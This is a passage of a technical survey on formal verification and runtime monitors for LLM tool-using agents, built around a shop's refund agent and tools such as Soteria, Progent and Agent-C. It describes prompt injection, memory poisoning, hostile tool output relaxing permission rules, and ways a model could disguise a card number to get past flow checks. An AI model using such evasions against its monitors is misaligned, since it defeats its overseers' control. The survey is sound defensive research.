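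They tested 17 commercial devices. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functionality. The project page by secgroup, the Venice side of the collaboration, later listed attacks on ten of 18 hardware devices. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and the rest were safe because they lacked that function.

For six of the ten vulnerable devices, the first attack Tookan found was much cruder than any attack in the table. Tookan requested the value of a sensitive key and the device returned it, which the standard explicitly forbids. A proof about the standard would not have protected the owners of those devices, because the devices didn't implement the standard.

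Key integrity is worth checking as well as secrecy. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) extended the Delaune model to attackers who overwrite a stored key instead of reading it.

### A fix that leaves the interface alone

By 2021 the standard had reached version 3.0 but, as Focardi and Luccio complain, still gave no guidance on preventing wrap-then-decrypt. Many customers had by then moved to cloud security modules, where they can't switch off dangerous commands.

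Their solution gives different powers to different users. Ordinary applications may call every command, but they can wrap a sensitive key for export only with a trusted key. A separate key manager creates the trusted keys, and a security officer marks them as trusted. These keys may never encrypt or decrypt data, and no other key may wrap them. Focardi and Luccio modelled this in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, with an attacker who fully controls an application but can't impersonate the key manager or the security officer. Tamarin proved automatically that sensitive keys stay secret for any number of users, keys and sessions, a stronger result than the bounded search gave.

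The proof assumes that two kinds of people (or their management software) follow strict rules. This seems a good trade, since they perform few operations and are much harder for attackers to reach than a production application. C2 depends on a similar division, so it offers little protection if the agent can log in as the colleague who approves refunds.

Proofs can also contain errors. *Strands Rocq* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2025) rebuilds an earlier pen-and-paper proof for a key-management interface in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, and corrects several mistakes. It also shows that some conditions in the original analysis were unnecessary. Without them, the analysis can prove that the most complex example in the original work is secure, which it could not do before.

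They also partly solve the problem of combining specifications. A protocol proof usually lists what the attacker can do. Busi and colleagues instead list only the sensitive operations the attacker must not perform, such as encrypting with a particular key, and allow everything else. If a second protocol never performs those operations, the first protocol's proof already covers it as a possible attacker, so the proof still holds when the two run together. They combined two simple authentication protocols this way. The method works only for safety properties, so it wouldn't reveal that the shop's refund and email rules together block every refund.

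### Browsers, network protocols and databases

Design-stage analysis has found similar errors in systems with quite different commands. *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) uses Alloy to model browsers, servers and the network. The weakest attacker in the model runs a malicious website, while stronger ones control the network or post content on honest sites. Checking five web security mechanisms against the model revealed two known vulnerabilities and three new ones. One of the mechanisms let users log in once for many sites. It was based on Kerberos, an established login protocol, but was vulnerable because it replaced Kerberos's client software with cookies and redirects.

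Researchers analysed TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic, while its designers could still change it. In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, with an attacker who controls the network. The draft met its main goals. They then added a planned feature that let a client prove its identity after the connection was open. Using Tamarin, they found that an attacker could use a resumed session to impersonate the client, and the standard's working group confirmed the problem. A feature added to a sound design needs its own analysis, as does a fifth tool added to the refund agent.

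*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes applying TLA+ to the designs of the company's storage and database services. The main threat was machines failing and restarting at the worst moments, rather than a hostile caller. In DynamoDB, a database, the model checker found a bug that could lose data and took at least 35 steps to reproduce. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. Engineers new to TLA+ got useful results within two or three weeks. They verified the designs but not the code, so the refinement gap remained: the code could still differ from the verified design. Marc Brooker, a co-author, now argues for confining AI agents.

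### When a person is part of the system

If the request_approval window cuts off a digit and shows $62.00, the human approver may approve a $620 refund even though every formula about the tools remains true.

*A Methodology for Secure Interactive Systems* (Beuster, 2008), a doctoral thesis at Koblenz, extends formal verification to interfaces of this kind. It models the program as a transition system, much like the refund specification, and the user as another, which includes the user's goals and beliefs about the program's state. Temporal logic describes how the two may interact, and a separate logic covers the individual procedures in the code. Beuster applied the method to a text-based email client, where the dangers include sending a message with the wrong content or to the wrong person. A basic design for the client's main loop failed verification once the model included the screen,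 so he developed an improved loop.

Because nobody can prove how people will behave, Beuster writes down a few simple assumptions about the user, turns them into instructions for her, and proves security on the condition that she follows them. The result is weaker than a proof about software alone, but it makes explicit an assumption that is otherwise hidden in C2. For the shop, the assumption might be that the approver reads the order number and the amount before she clicks.

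### Limiting what a device leaks

A device can return the right answer to every command and still leak a secret through the time it takes to respond. Athalye (2024), in *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, gives the example of a device that guards a backup key with a PIN. Its specification is 17 lines of pseudocode. The device returns the key for a correct PIN, returns an error for a wrong one, and refuses everything after ten wrong guesses in a row. If the PIN is four random digits, a thief's chance of guessing it within ten tries is ten in 10,000, or 0.1%.

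The programmer might compare PINs with C's standard string comparison, which stops at the first character that differs. The thief can then tell from the response time how many leading digits were right, and work out the PIN one digit at a time. Or the device might reply before it has saved the new count of wrong guesses. A thief who cuts the power at that moment keeps the wrong guess from being counted. The iPhone 5s had a bug like this.

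Ordinary refinement misses the timing leak, because every answer matches the specification. Basin explains that such leaks are not properties of single traces at all. To rule one out, a proof has to compare runs that differ only in the secret. In simplified form, for a public input x and any two secrets s and s′:

time(x, s) = time(x, s′)

Properties of this type, which concern sets of traces, are called hyperproperties.

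A device that checks PINs must leak some information, because each rejected guess reveals that the PIN is something else. It therefore can't satisfy a rule that nothing may depend on the secret, so Athalye uses the specification to define how much may leak. His "information-preserving refinement" requires that a caller who observes the real device, down to the signals on its wires in each clock cycle, learns nothing beyond what the specification's answers would reveal. He built and verified several devices this way. One of them, which signs certificates, runs 2,300 lines of code on a processor described in 13,500 lines of Verilog, a hardware design language. It leaks no more than its 40-line specification allows, so anyone who wants to know what a caller can learn from the device can read those 40 lines instead of the rest.

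### Building the parts separately

Athalye's proofs cover a complete device built by one team, but most systems combine parts from several suppliers, and nobody sees the inside of all of them. *Information-flow interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each component declare which of its variables must not influence which others. An assumption forbids a flow in the component's surroundings, and a guarantee forbids a flow through the component. A "closed" guarantee covers the two combined, because sometimes neither alone causes a leak.

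The first example is a car in which a wheel sensor and two distance sensors send data over a shared cable. The wheel data goes to the odometer and the distance data to the brakes, and the wheel data must never influence the brakes. If the cable's specification only repeats this requirement, the check fails, because something outside the cable could mix wheel data into a distance reading, which the cable would then deliver to the brakes. The cable's specification must therefore assume that this won't happen, and the sensor team must guarantee that it won't.

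Once these declarations fit together, each team can build its part without knowing how the others work. Bartocci and colleagues prove that any parts that satisfy their own declarations will together meet the overall requirement. The engineer still has to decide how to divide the system, but she can use the theory to check whether a proposed division is sound. The theory also takes each component's flows as given, so another method must show that the real component has no others.

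### What carries over to agents

Most of this applies directly to the refund agent. Its tools form a small set of commands, like those of PKCS#11. The refund specification lets the caller issue any command, as the analyses of key-storage devices do. C1 to C3 are few and precise enough to check against every order of calls. The PKCS#11 experiments are a strong reason to run that check whenever the shop adds a tool, since most of the repairs looked sufficient until a model checker tested them.

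The analogy fails for free text. In the Delaune model, an attacker can transform data only through a short list of operations, which keeps the number of possible arguments finite. But send_email accepts any text. A language model can spell out a card number in words, translate it into Finnish or hide it in the first letters of a poem, and no short list of rules covers every way of disguising it. Flow declarations are of limited help, because the model may use anything in its context when it writes the email, so the only safe declaration is that every output may depend on every input. If the model sees a card number, the check for C4 fails, even if the other teams have built their parts carefully.

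The effect of the wrap command fits on one line, but nobody could write such a line for a tool that runs arbitrary code or controls a web browser, because its effect depends on the code the agent writes or the website it visits. If the shop gave its agent such a tool, the designer could assume that it may do anything its network access and credentials permit, but then she could keep C3 only by making sure the tool can't reach the payment system. Or she could replace it with several narrow tools whose effects she can describe. The manufacturers of the eight safe devices did something similar when they left out key wrapping, and their customers lost a function that some of them presumably needed.

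## How is an agent's design checked before it acts?

The check-and-repair routine that exposed the flaws in PKCS#11 also works on the refund agent. Even a tiny model can expose a serious mistake in how the shop might implement C2.

### An approval for the wrong amount

Suppose the first design stores approval as a yes/no flag. When the human approver agrees to a refund, request_approval sets the flag to yes. The issue_refund guard then allows any refund above $500 while the flag is yes.

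The designer needs a model with finitely many states, so she includes one customer with one $900 order and allows only three amounts, $300, $600 and $900. She also needs something to compare the flag with, so the model keeps a separate record of the amounts the human approved. The guard never reads this record, which exists only so that the checker can test C2 at each refund. (Verification researchers call this a ghost variable.)

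The model has 40 reachable states. Either the customer is unverified and has received nothing, or she is verified and has received $0, $300, $600 or $900. Each of these five cases can occur with any of the eight possible sets of approved amounts. The checker soon returns a counterexample:

| Step | Flag | Approved amounts | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | none | $0 |
| verify_identity succeeds | no | none | $0 |
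| request_approval for $600 succeeds | yes | $600 | $0 |
| issue_refund for $900 | yes | $600 | $900 |

Only C2 fails in this run. C1 holds because the customer passed the identity check, and C3 holds because she had paid $900. C2 can fail this way without anyone attacking the agent, for example if a customer asks for $600, waits for the approval and then remembers that she had returned a second item.

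The obvious repair is to store the approved amounts and compare them with the refund. The designer runs the checker again and it finds nothing, but she has only modelled one order. Once she adds a second customer with her own $900 order, the checker finds another three-step run. The agent verifies the second customer, gets approval for $600 on the first order and refunds $600 on the second. The approval has to be tied to both the order and the amount, as in the earlier TLA+ specification:

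```
first design:    a <= 500 \/ flag
first repair:    a <= 500 \/ a \in approvedAmounts
second repair:   a <= 500 \/ <<o, a>> \in approved
```

The second repair passes in all 1,600 states of the larger model.

### What a bounded check establishes

That result covers runs of any length, because the model has finitely many states and the checker visits all of them. But it covers only a limited number of customers, orders and amounts. Alloy usually limits the length of the run as well. The check on the first repair was also correct, but only for a shop with one order.

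A bound can also make the checker miss a mistake in less obvious ways. Suppose the shop decides that each approval should cover only one refund. In a model with $900 orders, the checker would never find an approval above $500 that the agent uses twice, because C3 already blocks a second $600 refund. With a $1,200 order, it would find one quickly. Raising all the bounds isn't practical, because each extra customer with one order multiplies the number of states by 40, and ten of them give about 10^16 states.

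A short argument shows that the second repair works for a model of any size. A refund above $500 runs only if its order and amount are in `approved`, and they are added only when a human agrees. The model checker helped find the two designs for which no such argument exists. Neither method checks the shop's code, which still needs a refinement proof.

### Starting from what could go wrong

The checker could test C2 only because somebody had already thought of it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* therefore begins with a hazard analysis. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from high-risk fields such as aviation, to look for harm that arises from interactions between parts that each work correctly.

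Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob, giving the appointment as the reason in the subject line. There is no attacker, and every tool works as intended.

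The analyst first lists everyone the agent affects, including people such as Bob who never use it. She then writes down what each of them values, turns each value into a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause it. She decides which losses are serious enough to justify a requirement. In this example, she requires the agent to include only essential details in emails, to protect the user's privacy, and to notify attendees promptly, because Bob values timely news.

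The researchers then restate both requirements as conditions on tool calls. No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, and one email to each attendee must directly follow every update. To check the first condition, software has to know which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. They propose that every tool carry at least three labels:

- its capabilities, such as read-only or execute
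- the confidentiality of its data
- the trust level of its output

They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which currently has only optional hints. A rule could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and prompt the user when a label is "unsure".

Alloy quickly found a leak without such rules but found none with them. This was only a feasibility test, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. They also left it to future work to measure how many hazards the process catches, how often it interrupts users and how much it reduces the agent's usefulness.

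Still, hazard analysis can help designers notice what their limits fail to cover, which proof cannot do. If the loss to prevent is customers getting back more than they paid, a designer who starts from that loss is less likely to overlook store credit than one who starts from the issue_refund tool.

### Checking the workflow graph

Many developers use frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI to lay out an agent's work as a graph, rather than letting the model choose freely among all the tools. Each node is a step (a model call, a tool call or a human review), and each edge is a permitted move to another step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that automatically extracts this graph from four frameworks and checks it before deployment.

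Six of the checks concern the graph's structure. In one example, an agent sorts incoming email into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer has added a drafting step for normal email but forgotten to connect it to the sending step, so every normal email stops there. The program reports the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. A test would reveal the mistake only if it included a normal email.

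The program also checks rules about the order of steps. It turns each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads one event at a time and moves into a "violated" state if the rule is broken. It then searches all reachable pairs (v, q), where v is a node of the graph and q is a state of the automaton. If it reaches a pair in which q is "violated", some path through the graph breaks the rule. There are at most |V| × |Q| pairs, the number of nodes times the number of states, so the search takes little computation. The largest search in the study covered 24 pairs, and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

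Of 18 test workflows, five had structural defects and ten had no human review step. These figures don't show how common such defects are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included mistakes. They also concede that some of the ten workflows carry so little risk that they may not need human review. A more useful result is that the search found a missing review in one workflow after none of ten random runs had taken the faulty path.

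For the refund agent, this method would catch some mistakes but miss the problem with the approval flag. The basic human-review check tests only whether the graph contains a human step. A stricter version removes all the human steps and checks whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. Neither would catch the run that pays $900 on a $600 approval, because that run passes through the human step and the graph contains no amounts. The stricter version would also raise a false alarm about refunds of $500 or less, which need no approval.

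Its rule language also has no operator for the past, so C1 cannot be translated into it directly. The researchers' own rule for approving software deployments requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so it allows a deployment to happen before anybody has approved it. For a refund, approval at that point would be too late. All 15 rules in the study fit the language, but Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote both the rules and the language.

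### Checking the protocols between agents and tools

An agent usually reaches its tools and other agents through a shared protocol, so a flaw in the protocol affects everyone who uses it. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, analyse five such protocols, including MCP and A2A (which lets one agent hand tasks to another). They collect the statements in each protocol's documents about what software must, should or may do (37 for MCP) and turn them into a TLA+ model. Each step in the model belongs to the protocol, the environment (such as a credential expiring) or an attacker, so a counterexample shows whether the violation needs an attacker.

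They check the models against 11 security principles, each written as an invariant. One says that an agent can't pass on powers that it never had:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

The set delegation[A][B] contains the capabilities that agent A has given to agent B. One requirement is that closing a session also revokes its credentials. Running the model checker separately for each principle gives a counterexample for each one that fails, because a single run stops at the first violation.

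Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations across the five protocols, but not all of them are bugs, because many of the principles are not in the protocols' own documents. A2A's specification sets no limits on delegation, so a violation of a delegation principle is a gap in the design. MCP's documents do require servers to sanitise tool outputs, but Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software does not. They keep a separate category for counterexamples caused by errors in their own models.

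The next stage replays the counterexamples against real software, much as Tookan did with security tokens. An adapter translates each step of the trace into calls to an official implementation, and a test checks whether the violation occurs there too. A successful replay is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the model being right. The researchers ran 42 tests and say that these confirmed violations, but they have withheld the full results until the affected developers have had time to respond, so outsiders can't yet assess them.

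They also modelled five ways of joining protocols through a bridge, a program that passes requests from one to the other. Of 21 invariants for these combinations, 20 failed, mostly because no protocol specifies any security rules for bridges. In one pattern, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through another protocol that has no consent mechanism. The shop would have this problem if its agent could pass a $900 refund request to a second agent that has its own access to the payment system and never asks for approval.

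The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities. The counterexamples also hold in larger systems, but a principle that passes in these models could fail in a chain of four agents, just as the first repair to the refund agent failed once there was a second order.

### Verifying a plan before any tool runs

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, verifies the plan that a model writes for a particular task. The model must write the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each edge is a tool call with a condition for taking it. Soteria then uses Dafny to check three things.

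The first is that each tool call satisfies its contract. At each state s, the verifier keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known by that point, such as the results of earlier calls. For a call with arguments v, on a branch with condition g, it has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

where P is the tool's precondition, for example that the amount is positive.

The second check is for progress. If the branches out of a state s have conditions g₁ to gₙ, then Σ(s) must imply that at least one of them is true. A refund plan that continues when the approver agrees but has no branch for a refusal fails this check. The verifier also rejects any plan with a state that can never occur.

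The third check covers rules about the whole trace, such as C2. The verifier adds a log of the relevant calls, with their arguments and results, which serves the same purpose as the separate record in the refund model. It must prove that, at every end point of the plan, each logged refund above $500 has an earlier logged approval for the same order and amount. A plan that requests approval for $600 and then refunds $900 fails. The model then receives the error message and can retry up to eight times. If no retry fully succeeds, the system uses the best partly verified plan and warns the model about the unproved rules.

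He and colleagues tested this on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks with files and command lines. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88.0% of the airline tasks correctly and without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. The corresponding figures were 90.4% and 46.5% for the retail tasks, and 18.6% and 11.6% for the file tasks.

They also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. Success again means completing the task without a violation.

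| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| + verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| + reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| + monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan prevents surprisingly few violations. A proof about a plan only helps if the model follows the plan, and nothing in this experiment forces it to. The violations stop only in the last row, where a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, whether or not the model follows the plan. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the final increase in success depends on having one. Two other groups' monitors, which use no plans, reached 50% and 48% success with GPT-5.4-mini, but they let some violations through, so their results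 aren't directly comparable.

### Verifying the code that makes the decision

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify a different object, the code that decides whether to allow an action. A language model reads a safety request in plain English and writes a Python function to enforce it, along with conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs automatically written tests and passes the code to Nagini, a verifier for Python, which tries to prove

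{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if C_pre is true when the function p starts, C_post is true when it finishes. For C2, C_post could require that the function return "allow" only if the amount is at most $500 or the list of approvals contains that order and amount. If the proof fails, the model tries again. This happens offline, and the finished function checks each action while the agent runs.

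On a benchmark of attacks such as prompt injection and false entries in the agent's memory, the average attack success rate against agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51.9% to zero. The agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. A language model that simply judged each action against the rules also stopped every attack, but the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks. When the researchers added their components one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Formal verification may well help against attacks outside the benchmark, but these results are not evidence that it does.

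The system made no mistakes on a second benchmark, which covers access to hospital databases. On a third, which restricts what certain users may do on websites, it caught all the forbidden actions with one model and 99% with two others, but it also blocked some permitted actions. A forbidden action can get past a proved function because, at run time, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If the model extracts $600 when the agent is about to pay $900, the function will correctly apply the rule to the wrong amount. The refund agent can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call. Miculicich and colleagues also note that a model writes the conditions, so a person still has to check that they match what the user intended.

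Neither system has had much independent testing, which is typical of the field. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade for certainty because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

### Agents that plan as they go

Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions. This suits an agent that receives a complete task and works through it alone, but a customer-service agent rarely has such a plan, because it may learn halfway through a conversation that the customer has two orders or wants a replacement after all. A workflow graph doesn't solve this. If the graph is just one model step that can call any tool and then return to itself, it allows every possible order of calls, and the check will show that nearly every ordering rule can be violated.

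Soteria's plans can branch to handle different answers from a tool, but they can't return to an earlier state because the verifier needs a graph without cycles. The system therefore writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message, and the proof for the old plan no longer applies. This is expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents on average, compared with 3.1 cents for the same model without any safeguards.

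Sub-plans partly solve this problem, because many of the procedures within an open-ended conversation are short and predictable. The shop could write a sub-plan for refunds that verifies the customer, checks the amount, asks for approval if necessary, and then pays or declines. After the verifier has checked this sub-plan once, the planner can use it like a single tool. The proof of the larger plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract, not on its internal steps.

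In the airline tests, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to eight. With sub-plans, the system produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 without them, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which are easier for a model to correct than a plan that breaks a rule. Dividing the work this way seems right, although it helps only with requests that the shop's written procedures anticipate.

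He and colleagues also describe a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode can block the harmless lookup because the plan doesn't include a lookup at that point. In normal mode, the model may make any call that the monitor allows.

The shop doesn't need a plan to check C1 to C3, because its model already lets the agent propose any call at any time. A verified plan is more useful for rules about what the agent must do later. For example, one rule in the file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor can block the write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterward. A verified plan includes that read on every path to a successful finish, though the agent still has to follow the plan.

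## How is a constraint enforced at each tool call?

In the tests of Soteria, violations stopped only when a monitor checked each call just before it ran. James Anderson described such a component, called a reference monitor, in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks whether a program may use a protected resource, such as a file. It must run on every attempt and be small enough to verify, and the programs it restrains must not be able to tamper with it.

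For the refund agent, the first requirement means that the payment system accepts requests only from the monitor. Protection against tampering must cover the monitor's records as well as its code. If the agent had a tool for editing the shop's database, it could add a customer to `verified`, and the monitor would then allow the refund even if its code were correct.

A monitor for C1 to C3 needs only a few dozen lines of code, so it can easily be small enough to verify, whereas a language model acting as judge is too large. *VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that having language models check their own actions made performance 41% worse, mainly because they confused the order of events or got the arithmetic wrong. Both kinds of error matter for the shop, since C1 concerns order and C3 is a sum. With a symbolic checker outside the model, there were no violations in 28,080 runs with four models.

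### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps taken so far and can do nothing but stop the run.

1. The monitor watches one run at a time, so the rule must depend on that run alone.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If it stops a run after some sequence of steps, it also stops every other run that begins the same way. Unless all of those runs break the rule, it is stopping runs that it should allow.
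3. It has to act at some definite moment, so it must stop every bad run after finitely many steps.

Every bad run therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

*Enforceable Security Policies* notes that the first step excludes rules about information flow because these rules, like timing leaks, can't be judged from a single run. C4 therefore needs additional mechanisms.

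Not every safety property is enforceable. "Every refund request gets an answer within 14 days" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because the deadline can pass without any call for the monitor to refuse. C1 to C3 are enforceable because only a call to issue_refund can break them, and the monitor can always refuse that call.

Schneider writes enforceable rules as automata. For C1, each customer needs an automaton with two states, "unverified" and "verified". A successful identity check moves it from the first to the second. In the "unverified" state, it has no transition for a refund on that customer's orders, so the monitor refuses the call. The set `verified` in the specification stores the states of all these automata at once. A short run might go as follows:

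| Proposed call | State before | Decision | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund, $80 | unverified | block | error message | unverified |
| verify_identity | unverified | allow | false | unverified |
| issue_refund, $80 | unverified | block | error message | unverified |
| verify_identity | unverified | allow | true | verified |
| issue_refund, $80 | verified | allow | paid | verified |

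The second and fourth rows contain the same call, so the monitor has to read results as well as requests.

### Monitors that edit the run

Schneider's monitor would have ended this run at the first row. Monitors for AI agents usually return an error and let the agent continue, which already makes them more powerful than his. Edit automata, a later theoretical model, are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They have been proven able to enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

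Suppose the shop requires that every refund eventually be followed by a confirmation email. A monitor that can only stop the run can't enforce this, because at any point the agent might still send the email. An editing monitor can send a standard email as soon as the refund goes through.

An editing monitor can also hold back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable, then release them together. This is less useful for agents because the model normally needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, and a refund that the monitor is holding back has no result yet.

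### Triggers, checks and responses

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) presents an early agent monitor that checks each proposed action against a set of rules and raises an error if a rule forbids it. Later systems differ mainly in what their rules can refer to and what happens after a refusal.

In the language of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, a rule consists of a trigger, some checks and a response. Their example makes an agent ask its user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. C2 might look like this:

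```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_500
    !approved_for_this_order_and_amount
enforce
    stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec evaluates both checks and, if both are true, carries out the response. The response can end the run, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. Each check is a Python function that can read the whole run so far, so AgentSpec can also express C1 and C3. But AgentSpec doesn't verify those functions. If the second check compared the amount but ignored the order, it would reproduce the bug that the model checker found once the shop had two orders.

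In tests from early 2025, AgentSpec blocked every dangerous instruction given to a household robot, across ten categories of hazard. Without it, the robot carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst category. With AgentSpec, the robot's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so this result is only weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle dangers that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, write rules for a coding agent after seeing 75 of 750 risky cases. Those rules caught 87% of the remaining cases.

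### Permissions that shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler rules, each of which allows or forbids a single tool under conditions on its arguments. Prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. This default would have kept the agent from using the forgotten issue_credit tool until somebody wrote a rule allowing it.

A Progent rule can't refer to earlier calls, so the rule set itself has to change as the run proceeds. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. Since a malicious email among those results could mislead the model, an SMT solver compares each new rule set P′ with the old one, P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

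A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the rules.

C2 fits this scheme well. The shop starts by allowing refunds of up to $500. When a customer is due $620, the model proposes a rule that allows that amount on that order, the solver finds that this adds a permission, and a human decides whether to approve it. C3 fits badly because the model would have to propose a lower limit for the order after each partial refund. The solver can prevent the rules from loosening without approval, but it can't make the model tighten them. Progent also supports fixed rules that apply to every task and that the model can't override, but these too are checked against only the current call.

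When GPT-4o (a 2024 model) both ran the agent and wrote the rules, the success rate of prompt-injection attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every expansion automatically. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o wrote good rules and was rarely fooled, but it doesn't test the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them.

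*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update step to relax those rules. The solver check answers only the second objection, and only if the approver is careful.

### Checking the result as well as the call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) enforces a contract, {P} t {Q}, for each tool t. It keeps a record of trusted facts and offers the model only those tools whose precondition P holds in that record. After a tool runs, ToolGate checks the result against the postcondition Q. It uses the result to update the record only if the check succeeds, and otherwise discards it.

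This works well for a search tool that returns nonsense, but it is dangerous for payments. Suppose the agent refunds $620 on a $620 order, and the payment provider pays but sends back a garbled receipt. The postcondition fails, so the recorded total stays at zero. If the agent tries again, the precondition holds and the customer gets another $620. To enforce C3, the monitor should add the refund to the total before the request goes out, and remove it only if the provider confirms that the payment failed.

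Liu and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks but did not measure how often they broke a rule. In January 2026, with GPT-5.2 as the model, ToolGate completed 90% of a set of financial-analysis tasks, and the best alternative completed 85%.

### Putting the whole trace to a solver

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a rule language for the order of calls. C1 becomes:

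```
before(
  issue_refund(order = o), True,
  v: verify_identity(customer = c),
  output(v) == true && state(owner(o)) == c
)
```

The `state` expression looks up the order's owner in the shop's own records, so the model can't supply a false one. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. In simplified form, for every order o and every position t in the trace:

call(t) = issue_refund(o) ⇒ there is a t′ < t with call(t′) = verify_identity(owner(o)) and result(t′) = true

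When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far. An SMT solver then checks whether the trace can be completed without breaking any rule. If it can't, or if the solver runs out of time, the call doesn't run. The proof that a compliant trace stays compliant after each call assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. The guarantee could therefore fail if a colleague issues refunds through a different system.

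Tests of Agent-C in December 2025 used simulated retail and airline customers. Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with Soteria, the informative figures are the lower ones, measured without Agent-C. They combine 165 ordinary tasks with 34 in which the user tries to get the agent to break a rule. On retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C obeyed the rules in 93% of ordinary runs but only 24% of adversarial ones.

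The paper also reports that GPT-5 completed more tasks within the rules with the monitor (70.6%) than without it (66.1%). Its separate results for retail (71.0% to 73.6%) and airlines (38.0% to 42.8%) imply lower averages, about 61% without the monitor and 64% with it. Either way, the monitor didn't make the agent less useful in these tests.

### Dead ends

Dantas and colleagues judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. That seems too pessimistic for C1 to C3, where checking each step against stored facts covers a run of any length. C1 to C3 can't trap the agent either, because it can always comply by ending the run. The criticism is fairer when the rules also require the agent to do something. Suppose the shop adds two more:

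- After a refund, the agent must email the customer a confirmation before the run ends.
- The agent may email an address only if a new tool, check_address, has found it deliverable.

The agent has verified a customer and proposes an $80 refund before checking her address. The refund breaks no rule, so a monitor that blocks only imminent violations allows it. Agent-C's test would allow it too, because a compliant ending exists, in which the address turns out to be deliverable and the email goes out. But if the address is undeliverable, the agent may neither send the email nor finish without it. The shop has paid the money and the agent has no compliant way to end the run. (Agent-C marks such runs as ending in error, and its guarantee for complete runs doesn't cover them.)

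To avoid this, the designer can treat the run as a game. The agent chooses the calls, the environment chooses the results, and the agent must be able to finish within the rules whatever the environment does. A program can solve such a game by working backward. It starts with W₀, the positions in which the run has ended with every duty fulfilled, and repeatedly adds positions from which the agent can force its way there:

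W_{k+1} = W_k ∪ {agent's turn, and some call leads into W_k} ∪ {environment's turn, and every result leads into W_k}

If the game has finitely many positions, the set eventually stops growing, and the monitor blocks any call that leads out of it. For the verified customer, it gives:

| Refund paid? | Address check | Can the agent be sure of finishing within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| no | not run | yes, it can check the address or end the run |
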